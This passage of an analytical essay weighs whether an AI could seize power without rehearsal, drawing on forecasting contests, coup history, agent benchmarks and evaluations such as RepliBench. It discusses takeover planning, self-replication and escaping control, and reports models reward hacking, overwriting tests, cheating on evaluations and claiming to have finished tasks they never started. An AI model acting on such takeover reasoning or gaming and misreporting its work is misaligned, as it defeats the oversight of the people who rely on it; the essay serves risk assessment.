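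Lee also expected AI performance on many tasks to level off around the human level. He imagined a graduate student who reaches the frontier of physics after reading 20 textbooks. Reading 200 would not give her a superhuman understanding of the subject, because the other 180 contain little that she doesn't already know. An AI that had absorbed everything people know would face the same limit.

In mathematics this has turned out to be wrong. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls doubting in 2025 that language models were very good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He dropped that doubt once they were solving important open problems in mathematics. However, mathematics belongs on the chess side of Lee's contrast, because a proof is either valid or not, a computer can often check it, and nobody has to build anything or wait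 for an enemy to respond. So these results refute the argument from textbooks but leave the argument from filaments largely unaffected.

### What a better planner could do

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that designs microscopic machines and has them made in secret. In an October 2023 interview with Bostrom, Lee doubted that anyone could get such machines to work without years of testing. Bostrom agreed that this was a challenge, but said that a smarter designer sees more of the possible designs. Such a designer can avoid a molecular structure that works only if certain physical quantities have exactly the right values, which somebody would have to measure, and pick one that works across a wide range of values. Bostrom compared this to Lego, where the right brick clicks into place and nobody needs to measure it afterwards.

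In terms of the table above, Bostrom's planner looks for steps where L is below 1. An AI planning a takeover in the same way would avoid any plan that relied on guessing how a particular minister would react, and look for one that worked however the minister reacted. This is a good answer to the claim that a planner must know every detail in advance, but it doesn't show that such a robust plan exists for takeover. Unlike molecules, people also change their behaviour when they find out what someone is building.

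Ricón expects AI to find surprising attacks on systems that it can simulate easily or that behave deterministically, such as software, but not equally surprising ways of steering a society. He quotes another writer's scenario in which an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy, eventually setting off a civil war in Brazil, and says he is very sceptical that anyone could build a world model accurate enough to plan this. He thinks large social processes would be about as predictable to an AI as to a very smart person with some specialised software.

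Even so, Ricón thinks planning could be enough to make an AI dangerous. He rules out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, and asks what an AI could do with only speed, memory and better planning. He imagines a company the size of Google whose employees share thoughts directly, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster than normal. He concludes that an AI like this would be able to threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

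Ricón's conclusion is partly built into his premises. He defines the AI as having a world model vastly more accurate than a human's, at least in whatever matters for competing over resources. Sceptics of takeover doubt that an AI could get such a model without practice. He also assumes that every safeguard has failed. He therefore makes a good case that an AI with an excellent world model wouldn't also need science-fiction powers, but says much less about where that model would come from.

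Speed would help even an AI with an ordinary model. If it thought 100 times faster than its opponents, it could look at the result of each step and plan again before they had met to discuss it, but it would still have to wait just as long for each result.

Ricón also accepts the need for experiments more than his conclusion might suggest. The blogger Curtis Yarvin argued that an AI couldn't design a killer robot and quietly order the parts, because it would need somewhere to test the robot, just as rocket engineers still need test stands. Ricón calls this argument reasonable, though not conclusive, and doubts that anyone can engineer great robots without trial and error. The writer Kevin Kelly says that thinking alone cannot solve problems like ageing. Ricón answers that an AI could earn money online, invent a human identity and hire people to do the research. This concedes Kelly's point,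 because the AI would still be getting its experience from the world, and the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone would notice.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra describes how an AI could acquire a general world model. She imagines a company that trains a model first to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate what people do on a computer, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to do well at a wide range of tasks, which might include mathematical puzzles, strategy games, software and business advice.

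Varied training matters because it makes memorisation insufficient. Cotra says that earlier game-playing programs, such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, arguably memorised large numbers of move sequences, having played far more games than any human. A model that only had to predict one newspaper's wedding announcements could also rely on memorisation, but a model that has to predict many kinds of text very accurately would have too much to memorise, and crude statistics wouldn't be accurate enough. Training therefore pushes it towards principles that apply everywhere, such as how causes lead to effects and how people tend to think. Because the company wants an AI that can do original science, it also adds tasks that reward long-range planning and unconventional solutions. Cotra calls the result a generally competent creative planner.

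If Cotra is right, practice at thousands of other tasks can substitute for practice at takeover. Her account explains how general planning ability could arise, but she assumes that this kind of training will scale far enough to produce it, and says she won't defend that assumption in the essay. Reed observes that companies still pay engineers to build a training environment around a single failure, which counts against the assumption. Results on whole tasks that AI systems have never encountered are a more direct test.

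### Forecasting events

Planning requires predictions, and forecasting contests measure how well AI predicts future events. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same questions. In spring 2026 the questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March. The organisers hide the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them.

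Over the summer, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, since chance could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.935). Zero in the following table would mean that the two teams did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
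| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

As individuals, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

A second contest supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that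 the human scores date from a single round in 2024. The institute had already acknowledged this, and says its statistical adjustment for it becomes less reliable over time. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

Lee's plateau remains possible in forecasting. The bots went from 20 points behind to nearly even in about a year, and it is too early to say whether they will level off there or pull ahead.

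These systems can also make forecasts about a project without close precedents. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two of them about a new philanthropic effort to end respiratory infections, specifically whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One put the chance at 7%, the other at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster at 5–10%. The first system took five minutes and explained that a series of difficult requirements would all have to be met. Nobody will know until 2040 whether these were good forecasts, and their agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy because all the forecasters can read the same sources.

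Still, an AI able to do this could ask the same question about its own takeover plan, and would have some chance of noticing that the plan was unlikely to succeed. That partly answers juggins, but the AI would not learn from this how to improve the plan.

### Forecasting one's own moves

A forecaster doesn't have to change events. It only has to judge where they are already heading, and it can often do so by noticing which events tend to occur together. If ministers who lose the support of the newspapers usually resign within a month, a forecaster can use that pattern to predict a resignation. But a plotter can't infer from it that planting hostile stories would cause one, because both the bad press and the resignation may result from a scandal that the plotter can't create.

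Good forecasters also lean towards things staying as they are. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for answering questions about the news, but it mainly gives an AI trying to overturn the status quo a reason to expect failure, and is little help in working out which of its options would succeed.

Forecasters in a contest are also given the questions, whereas a planner has to come up with the possible actions itself, estimate how well each would work, and pick the best. This introduces a bias that decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. If a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimates of their chances of success are off by 10 percentage points in a typical case, some too high and others too low, the plan with the highest estimate will look about 32 points better than it is.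 With only ten plans, the exaggeration would be about 15 points. An AI that thought of more schemes would therefore be more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to choose a bad one because it had overestimated its chances.

A careful planner can correct for this by being more sceptical of the plans it rates highest. How sceptical it should be depends on how large its errors usually are, and it has no record of past takeover attempts to estimate that from. Bostrom's advice helps because plans that rest on fewer uncertain estimates leave less room for this error.

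An AI attempting takeover would also face opponents who can react to what it does. Tesla's deliveries don't depend on what a bot predicts about them, but if an AI acts on a prediction that a security team will overlook something, the action itself may draw the team's attention. A tie with professional forecasters is therefore good evidence that AI understands how the world is going, but much weaker evidence that it can predict how the world would respond to its actions.

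### Knowing and doing

An AI can also predict correctly and then do the wrong thing. *BALROG* (2024), a set of six game environments for testing language models, made this problem widely known. The models of the time did reasonably well on the easier games but were very far from solving the hardest, the dungeon game NetHack. They also failed to use knowledge they had, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap.

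Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a simple task. A model faces a row of buttons with unknown average payouts and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. A standard method scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus if it has had few presses, so that the player explores before settling on one. The researchers had Gemma2 27B, a fairly small Google model, write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model still pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time, and the button with the highest calculated score only 21% of the time.

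When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as the standard method. So most of its trouble came from exploring too little, which is a serious fault in an AI that has to act in unfamiliar situations.

More capable models have the problem too. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) gave four of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, the job of ordering stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Hidden troubles such as port congestion or a failing supplier showed up only as noisy warning signs. Each week the model placed an order and wrote down what it thought was going on. A model scored 0 if it did as well as a simple rule that ignores the signs, and 1 if it matched a program that calculates the probabilities from the same signs.

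All four models identified 84–88% of the hidden troubles, typically within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23. Two of them spotted the troubles slightly faster than the others but would have done better, on average, to ignore the signs and follow the simple rule. They appear to have overreacted, spending more on protection than it was worth. The models sometimes did too little as well. In the runs with long-lasting trouble, every model ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks in which it had correctly diagnosed a problem, although some of those weeks would have strained anyone's supplies.

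The comparison program had the advantage of knowing the true probabilities behind the simulation. This could explain why the models fell short of 1, but not why two of them fell below 0. The test was also easier than a contest with people in one important way, because nothing the model did could affect hidden troubles such as port congestion.

Other work from 2026 supports this. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) paired each decision in its tests with factual questions about the same situation. For every strong system tested, including a reasoning model, the main source of error was failing to act on facts that the system had right. The systems sometimes failed to combine the facts, got distracted by irrelevant details, or chose the wrong next step. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap in simple grid worlds by examining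 the models' internal workings as well as their answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) is closer to the problem of takeover because it studies strategic games. Models again failed to turn accurate estimates into the best action, even when they had stated those estimates.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests one possible cause. Some good strategies require acting at random with particular probabilities, and language models are bad at this even when they can identify the right probabilities. This could be a disadvantage against opponents, because a player who can't randomise becomes predictable.

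Some of these faults can be fixed without practice at takeover. A model with access to a computer can call a random number generator. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they carry it out themselves, and the fix is to let a computer run the code. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* suggests having a fast model read the situation and act while a separate planner decides what to aim for next.

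Training also helps. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to narrow the gap in smaller versions of Gemma2. At noughts and crosses, the smallest model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 would mean winning every game. But this training is itself practice on the kind of task being tested. An AI could get plenty of practice by managing stock or negotiating contracts for its users, but it would have far fewer chances to practise acting on a correct judgement that it was time to move against them.

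## What could an AI learn from records and stories of seized power?

People have seized power many times and written a great deal about it, so an AI that had never attempted a takeover could still read about people who had. How far reading could replace practice depends on how much the records reveal and how closely the cases resemble an AI takeover.

### How often coups succeed

Coups have the best statistics. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and counts it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. It lists 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Powell and Thyne still update the data, and added an attempt in Niger in August 2026.

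Half of these plotters succeeded, which counts against the missing rehearsal argument, because most of them had probably never led a coup before. Those who fail risk prison, exile or death, and those who succeed have less reason to try again. If a lack of practice usually led to failure, we would expect fewer of them to have succeeded.

Part of the explanation is that the coup leaders all already held posts inside the state, as the definition of a coup requires. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) describes some coups as "from below", but even these come from officers in the lower and middle ranks. A colonel who has never overthrown a government may have commanded troops for years and probably knows which of his colleagues dislike the president, so most of what he does during a coup is familiar to him. An AI would have a similar advantage only if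 people had already given it a similar position.

The 50% figure also overstates the chances of someone who is only starting to plot. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. They rejected 167 of the coups listed in 14 earlier datasets because nobody had openly tried to take power. If all of these were real plots, counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 36%. Many other plotters presumably gave up unnoticed, so the true rate could be much lower.

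### Why coups succeed

An AI would learn more from an explanation of why some attempts worked. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He argues that a coup works more like a coordination game than a battle or an election, because each officer wants to join whichever side the other officers will join. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and felt responsible for their soldiers.

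A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding. Joining a coup that fails would cost him J, and opposing one that succeeds would cost him O. He does better by joining if

p > J/(J + O)

If J is three times as large as O, he will join only if he is more than 75% confident. An announcement that raises his estimate from 70% to 80% therefore changes his decision, even if the announcement is false. If enough officers react the same way, the announcement becomes true. According to Singh, plotters therefore need the main radio and television stations, and should use them to say that they have already won rather than to explain why they are right. Coups led by generals succeed more often, partly because generals are better placed to make victory look certain.

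An AI could learn all this by reading, but the knowledge might not help much. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a major television station and broadcast to the nation, much as Singh would have advised. President Erdoğan then addressed the country through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that several other coups failed even though the plotters controlled national broadcasting. She suggests that a convincing message may depend on whether the army or the public already sees the government as illegitimate.

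Orbach's own cases add further exceptions. The officers who plotted against Hitler in July 1944 believed soldiers would not follow them while he was alive, and the plot fell apart once it was clear he had survived. In Tokyo in 1936, rebel officers seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. A reader who knew only the cases from Ghana could easily have missed the emperor's importance. An AI that had read about all these coups would know more of the factors that can matter, but it could still overlook the one that mattered in its own case.

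Singh's theory implies that a lack of precedents would hurt an AI in a second way. In the interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), he explains that officers are readier to support a coup in a country where the last one succeeded, because they expect others to support it too. No AI has ever taken over, so people would have little reason to expect one to win. Officers also give in partly because they would rather accept a rival's victory than start a civil war, and they might feel differently about surrendering to a machine. An AI that worked through a human faction could avoid both problems, at least for a while.

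Singh says coups are most common in countries that are poorer, have a history of coups, or are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. He cites the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based, as examples of governments with strong legitimacy. So most of the 457 attempts took place in countries quite unlike the ones an AI would have to overcome. Only 12 were in Europe. Four of those succeeded, but with so few cases the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

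### Whether plotters learn from each other

If second-hand experience is useful, plotters should benefit from earlier coups. In Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021), Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou think that the plotters of 2021 probably weren't learning tactics from one another, but may have learned that foreign governments would do little to punish them. Imitation can also be slow. The Free Officers' 1952 coup in Egypt probably inspired officers in Iraq, Yemen and Libya, who staged their own coups 6, 10 and 17 years later.

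Statistical studies conflict on whether coups spread. Powell and Ben Hammou cite research finding that a coup in Africa made others nearby more likely, and research on 106 years of Latin American history that found the opposite. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are coups really contagious?*, argue that earlier studies could not distinguish contagion from clustering or shocks that hit several countries at once.

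However, this research is about whether one coup leads to more attempts, not whether later plotters are more competent. A rough test of competence is whether coups succeeded more often as the record grew. In Powell and Thyne's data, the success rate peaked around 1970 and 1980, fell until about 2000, and then rose again, with 12 of the last 18 attempts succeeding. The rate didn't improve steadily, and 18 attempts are too few to show a new trend.

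The success rate might stay flat even if plotters were learning, because rulers learn too. *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, by Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, examines how governments divide their armed forces into rival organisations so that no single group can easily seize power. Using data from 1976 to 2005, they found that rulers copied this policy from countries with a similar history of coups, but not from countries with similar political systems. They think rulers look abroad because learning by trial and error could be fatal. The people guarding against an AI could likewise study the histories it had read.

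### Cortés and Pizarro

Francisco Pizarro is the best example of a conqueror learning from someone else's success. Hernán Cortés had landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had, but in 1519 he entered the city and captured its emperor. In 1532 Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in a similar way.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses these conquests to criticise a model of military takeover he considers simplistic, in which a conqueror needs more power than everybody else combined. He thinks the Spanish had better technology, but not by enough to explain their success, and that they were also better at strategy and diplomacy. They persuaded local people to fight for them, and judged well when they could get away with breaking their word. Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro learned some of this from Cortés. He first made the argument after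 reading only encyclopedia articles, and says that the history books he read later did not change his mind.

Critics reply that European diseases had already devastated both empires, and that horses and steel gave the Spanish a larger advantage than Kokotajlo allows. On disease, he answers that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean without its help. But Afonso had better ships than his opponents, so his case doesn't show how much technology helped the Spanish.

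The more important difficulty is that Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' skill to experience of similar ventures, which their opponents lacked. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa. This explanation is close to the sceptic's second premise, that competence comes from many examples or attempts. Kokotajlo accepts that an AI would presumably have no experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefit. The conquests can't be used to test that suggestion, because nobody thinks the Spanish won by being more intelligent than the Aztecs and Incas.

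Pizarro had spent more than two decades in the Americas by 1532, so his case shows that one good example can be valuable to someone who already has relevant experience. It probably also helped that the Incas had not heard how Cortés captured the Aztec emperor. An AI's opponents would know about both conquests.

### The rebels of 1848

An example can also mislead. On 24 February 1848, protesters in Paris overthrew King Louis Philippe. People were protesting in Baden three days later, in Vienna and Berlin by the middle of March, and in Copenhagen by 20 March. The political scientist Kurt Weyland writes in *Making Waves* that most of these challenges achieved little. The rulers of central and eastern Europe still controlled their armies, which they used to suppress the protests and take back their early concessions.

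Weyland attributes the failures to two mental shortcuts. People gave too much weight to a vivid event (the availability heuristic) and drew firm conclusions from one case because it looked like their own (the representativeness heuristic). Few asked whether their own king was as weak as the French one. In *The Tsunami of 1848*, Weyland (2014) cites students and military commanders who recorded how strongly even unfounded rumours affected events.

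Later waves spread more slowly and achieved more. Weyland measures progress with a standard scale that runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy:

| Wave | Average delay after the triggering event | Average change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe, 1830–31 | 5 months | +0.4 |
| Europe, 1848 | 5 weeks | about +1 |
| Europe, 1917–19 | 1.3 years | +4 |
| South America, 1974–90 | 5 years | +11 |

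He credits the improvement to mass parties and trade unions. Their leaders had better information, more capacity to process it and considerable political experience, so they held their followers back until the chances of success looked reasonable. After the Russian revolutions of 1917, for instance, party and union leaders elsewhere in Europe restrained their members until the war was nearly over.

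This is plausible, but four waves are thin evidence, and the scores for 1830 don't fit the pattern. There are also other explanations. For example, Germany and Austria had just lost a world war when they became democracies, which would have weakened their rulers however patient the opposition was. Still, the same error seems to have recurred in 2011, when communications were far better. *The Arab Spring* (2012) argues that people in many countries drew rash inferences from the fall of Tunisia's dictator that year.

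The rebels of 1848 would arguably have done better without the example of Paris, which persuaded them to act when they were likely to lose. An AI would have read about Vienna and Berlin as well, so it shouldn't make exactly the same mistake. It would have two of the three advantages that Weyland attributes to party leaders, information and the capacity to process it. It would lack the third, political experience, unless it had gained some from other work, and nobody knows how much of the leaders' better judgement came from that experience.

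The authorities also learned during the same crisis. Weyland finds in *Crafting Counterrevolution* that reactionaries at first also believed revolution would succeed everywhere. They then discussed the situation at length, adjusted their plans to conditions at home and regained control step by step. The rebels had planned around how their opponents behaved in the first few weeks. An AI could make a similar error by planning around people's confused response to an earlier, milder incident.

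### The dress rehearsal of 1905

The Russian Revolution is a better case for the sceptic. Strikes, mutinies and an armed rising in Moscow failed to overthrow the tsar in 1905, and Lenin's Bolsheviks took power in October 1917. In a 1920 passage reprinted by the Trotskyist organisation ICL-FI, Lenin called 1905 a "dress rehearsal" without which the victory of 1917 would have been impossible. He thought each month of that time taught people as much politics as a year of peaceful development. The soviets, the workers' councils in whose name the Bolsheviks later took power, first arose spontaneously during the 1905 struggle.

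Lenin thought that reading was still necessary alongside practice. In *Lessons of the Moscow Uprising* (1906), he welcomed a new book about the rising and said that the party urgently needed to absorb its lessons. But elsewhere he described the rising as a baptism of fire that hardened people who had previously been incapable of mass armed struggle, and no book could have done that. *The Great Dress Rehearsal*, by the Marxist writer Tony Cliff, adds that the 1905 revolution revealed the strengths, weaknesses and aims of each social class, and tested the parties. Nobody could have read about these things beforehand, because nobody yet knew them.

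Lenin was not a neutral witness, and he couldn't know what would have happened without 1905. The First World War may have done more to bring down the tsar than anything the revolutionaries had learned. If he was right, the case supports the second premise of the missing rehearsal argument but weakens the fourth. The failure of 1905 became practice because thousands of participants survived it and tried again. An AI could benefit in the same way only if copies or successors with the same aims survived a failed attempt and could learn from it.

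### What the record leaves out

Even a careful reader would learn less from these histories than their length suggests. Powell and Thyne found no evidence that 171 of the coups in earlier datasets had happened. If scholars can disagree about whether a coup happened, they are unlikely to know exactly how the plotters won over a particular garrison. Plotters who fail often die before they can explain what went wrong, and those who succeed have reasons to hide the bribes and threats that worked.

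Participants may also misremember or mislead. Singh interviewed people for around six hours each and checked their accounts with others who knew them. Some persuaded him that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic, but he then discovered that they had started plotting years earlier. He eventually gave up trying to establish motives. Public statements are also unreliable. Coup leaders used to defend military rule openly, but because foreign governments began to punish coups, they now tend to promise a quick return to democracy.

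The record also provides far less feedback than AI systems get in training. When half of all attempts succeed, each outcome provides one bit of information, so all 457 outcomes provide 457 bits, or less than 60 bytes. Accounts of the attempts contain far more information, but unlike repeated attempts at the same task, they rarely show what would have happened if the plotters had acted differently.

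No case involves an AI or the whole world. A successful plotter usually takes over a working state whose officials keep coming to work, and other countries remain independent. Success can also be brief. Lieutenant Colonel Damiba seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022, which meets the seven-day standard, but other officers overthrew him that September. An AI takeover would have to cover every country and last. But the record could also understate an AI's chances, because no plotter could copy himself or read every intercepted message within seconds.

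### Stories

Fiction fills some of these gaps. Novels and films describe machines taking over the world, often with details of the plan that real conspirators would keep secret. Training on them would expose a model to many schemes that nobody has tried.

Stories don't show whether their schemes would work in reality. A plan in a novel succeeds or fails because the author needs it to, and readers can object only if it seems implausible. Authors also skip tedious details, such as what to do when a supplier delivers late, and these may be where a real plan would go wrong. Fiction could also make an AI's choice of plan worse, because a longer list of schemes aggravates the optimiser's curse.

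An AI could check fictional schemes against what it knows about banks, networks or armies and discard the obviously bad ones. But it would be judging them by that other knowledge, and getting only the ideas from the stories.

### What reading does to a model

Experiments show that documents about AI can change how a model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than doing the task properly. They wrote two sets of artificial documents, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as a frequent reward hacker and the other saying that it never reward hacks. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. The researchers continued training models on one set or the other, then briefly trained them with rewards only for correct formatting.

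Models trained on documents that described Claude as cheating flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for their code. Models trained on documents that described Claude as not cheating did these things as often as before or less often. Further, more realistic training removed the worst behaviour, but slight increases in milder kinds remained.

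The documents made the models more inclined to overwrite a test, apparently because the models had learned that this is how Claude behaves. The models evidently had the skill to do it already, so the documents didn't teach them that.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of reading at an earlier stage by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying how much the training text said about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about aligned AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them. These were also changes in inclination, since the tests measured which action a model would choose, not whether it could carry the action out.

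Researchers could test whether reading improves skill by training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on histories of coups and conquests, and comparing how well they do in political strategy games against people. Neither experiment tried anything like this, but they suggest that stories of hostile AI could make a model more willing to attempt a takeover without making it better at one. If so, attempts would become more common and a larger share of them would fail.

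## Can skills practised separately be combined into a takeover?

An AI that could not rehearse a whole takeover might still get plenty of practice at the separate skills it would need. Companies already train and pay for AI that talks to customers, writes software, looks for security flaws and does research, and this work does not look like preparation for a takeover. If practising the skills separately is enough, an AI could have years of relevant experience before its first takeover attempt.

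### What ordinary work teaches

A takeover would probably need at least six subskills that people also want for ordinary reasons:

| Subskill | Ordinary practice | Left unpractised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Sales, teaching, customer service | Keeping the loyalty of people who have good reason to be suspicious |
| Software and security | Writing code, fixing flaws, attacking test networks with permission | Facing defenders who never agreed to a test and will investigate afterwards |
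| Earning and moving money | Trading, bookkeeping, paying suppliers | Holding on to money that banks and police want to recover |
| Managing people | Assigning work, checking it, settling disputes | Leading people with no employer or court to back up the instructions |
| Research | Designing experiments, working out why they failed | Doing research that outside experts can't be allowed to see |
| Long-range planning | Supply chains, construction, product launches | Planning against one's own supervisors |

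AI has improved quickly at the subskills that are easiest to test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading systems. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best models of late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, but the best models of mid-2025 succeeded over 40% of the time. Over roughly the same period, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level security tasks rose from under 9% to 50%.

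AISI also measured how far people's political opinions moved after a conversation with a chatbot. Larger models moved opinions further, and training a model to persuade had more effect than making it bigger. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Inaccurate claims might not matter in a single conversation, but a person who has been an AI's ally for several months has time to notice them.

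The evidence about handling money concerns AI's access more than its skill. AISI sorted over 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI to financial services and found that newly published ones increasingly let the AI make transfers and trades, rather than only read and analyse data. AISI reports no comparable test of managing people.

A model that does each part of a job well may still fail at the whole job. In laboratory science, the best models' advice on failed experiments scored almost 90% higher than human experts' advice. Yet models struggled when AISI asked them to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the pieces in online databases but might then join them in the wrong order.

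### Testing a danger in parts

Evaluators have the same problem, because they usually test a large danger by dividing it into smaller ones. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) covers autonomous replication, in which an AI spreads copies of itself across the internet. AISI adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an accident and works backwards to everything that would have to happen first. It concluded that an AI would need to obtain its own weights (the numbers that training produced), obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep running there without people regaining control. AISI divided these four abilities into 20 families of tests, with 65 tasks in total according to one part of its page and 86 according to another.

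The best of the seven models AISI first tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. These scores are generous because they count a task as solved if any of ten attempts works, and an AI that had to avoid attention would rarely get that many. If the attempts are independent, a model can reach 50% with only a 7% chance of success on each one, since 1 − 0.93^10 is about 0.5.

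AISI concludes from the results that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate, but that being able to do them all doesn't show that it can. The first conclusion assumes that replication requires every part on the list. For example, every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, but AISI notes that an AI with human helpers might not have to pass one. A low score can therefore make a model look safer than it is if the evaluators have overlooked a way around the difficult part.

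A model's behaviour during tests can also distort its scores. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, while others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its security evaluations, which could make models look more capable than they are.

Scores on tests of the separate skills have risen a lot. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The two models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI adds that an AI in the real world would have to carry out these actions in sequence without anyone noticing, which the separate tests don't measure.

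Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) divides cyberattacks in a similar way. DeepMind's researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and split each into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the final goal. Experts then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of DeepMind's skills test, but completed none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish.

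It is tempting to read this as a failure to combine skills. However, the second set may simply contain harder parts, so the two numbers can't tell us how much of the gap comes from combining. In any case, AI has since improved at long attacks. By spring 2026, AISI had tested two models that could complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, the second being OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (Results on other kinds of complete job are a separate matter.)

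Evaluators mainly use dangerous capability tests as an early warning, so they don't need to predict exactly how well an AI would combine the skills tested. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, DeepMind's Mary Phuong explained that the tests should trigger some time before anyone could exploit a dangerous ability, leaving time to add protections. An AI planning a takeover would need much more from the same scores, because it would have to know that the skills would work together. If its evaluators can't infer that from the scores, the AI probably can't either.

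### Whether the skills combine

Researchers have studied this question directly by teaching models some skills and testing them on tasks that need several at once. Nouha Dziri and colleagues gave an early example in *Faith and Fate* (2023), using problems that break into simple steps, such as multiplying whole numbers. They drew each calculation as a network of steps and found that models could do worse as the network became more complex.

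That result describes models from 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested what such training adds. They wrote 40 programs that generate mathematical problems, and used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems at a time to train a model with 7 billion parameters. They then tested three kinds of generalisation:

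- **Exploratory:** solving a harder problem of a familiar type, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on an eight-sided one.
- **Compositional:** solving a problem that needs two skills the model has practised only separately.
- **Transformative:** solving a problem on which the familiar method fails or becomes hopelessly slow, so that the model has to find a different one.

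Exploratory generalisation went fairly well. On one family of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. Compositional generalisation was much weaker. The trained model often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in most cases it gained about 6 points or nothing on problems that combined them. For instance, training on greatest common divisors and polynomial roots did not improve its accuracy on problems that needed both.

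Two pairs of skills did better, gaining 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a similar one, most of the gain disappeared. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if the skills are closely related and it has practised them enough. This suggests that an AI would have difficulty combining skills as different as hacking and diplomacy.

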